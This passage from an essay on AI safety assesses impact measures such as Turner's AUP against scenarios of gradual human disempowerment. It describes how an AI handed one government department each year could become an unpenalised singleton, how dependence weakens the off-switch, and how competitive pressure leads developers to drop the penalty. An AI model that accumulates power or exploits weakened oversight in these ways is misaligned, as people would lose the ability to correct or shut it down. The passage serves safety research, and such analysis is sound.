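*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disaster. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process is effectively irreversible. In the other, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, AI gradually weakens economic and political systems, making them more likely to collapse. A collapse would be easy to notice, but it might not result from any one agent's decision, in which case an impact measure would have no decision to penalise.

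Both accounts assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a substantial assumption, because people who noticed the trend might interrupt it. But AUP would give them little warning. A measure of human power would be a better warning, since it could fall no matter who or what gained power.

Neither account refutes Turner's claim about singletons, because people can lose control without any single agency gaining it. The claim faces a more direct difficulty if people hand power to one AI. Suppose a government plans to put an AI in charge of one more department each year unless the AI refuses. Accepting leads to the same result as doing nothing, so the formula doesn't penalize it. After enough years the AI might be a singleton, with far greater attainable utilities than it had at the start. The change would be drastic, as Turner expected, but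 the formula would attribute all of it to the baseline and penalize the AI only for refusing.

Growing dependence on an AI also weakens the off-switch as a deterrent, because people who can't run a hospital or a port without the AI are less likely to turn it off, whatever it does.

### When competitors drop the penalty

Christiano's scenario depends on people feeling unable to slow down, and the same pressure would discourage them from using an impact measure. Turner's list of reasons for pessimism about impact measures included the extra computation, the engineering work and the time spent raising the agent's impact budget from a low setting. A low-impact agent is also less useful by design. Turner thought these drawbacks would be serious and that developers would be tempted to allow their agents more impact than is safe.

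A reader had a related worry that AUP would stop an AI from gaining power for its user, who would then prefer a system without the penalty. Turner replied that the formula doesn't directly penalise gains for the user. This makes users more likely to adopt the method, but it also means the penalty would not reliably stop a user from seizing power with the agent's help.

Designers could save time by starting where the theorem does instead of working up from one paperclip. But they would have to trust their estimate of how much impact the smallest catastrophe has, and a designer rushing to beat competitors has a reason to make that estimate high.

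Safety would then depend on the least careful developer. Turner described this as an unfavourable game that ends as soon as someone sets the budget too high or discards the measure. Suppose fifty developers can build a dangerous agent, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of dropping the penalty. The chance that at least one drops it is about 64% within a year and over 99% within five years.

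The developers who kept the penalty couldn't use their own agents to stop the one who dropped it, since that would require the kind of power the penalty is meant to prevent. They would need laws, inspections or agreements among themselves. Low-impact agents might help draft these, but people would have to enforce them. Turner later broadly agreed with the pessimism about using impact measures this way, but still thought the research worthwhile because it helps people understand why agents seek power.
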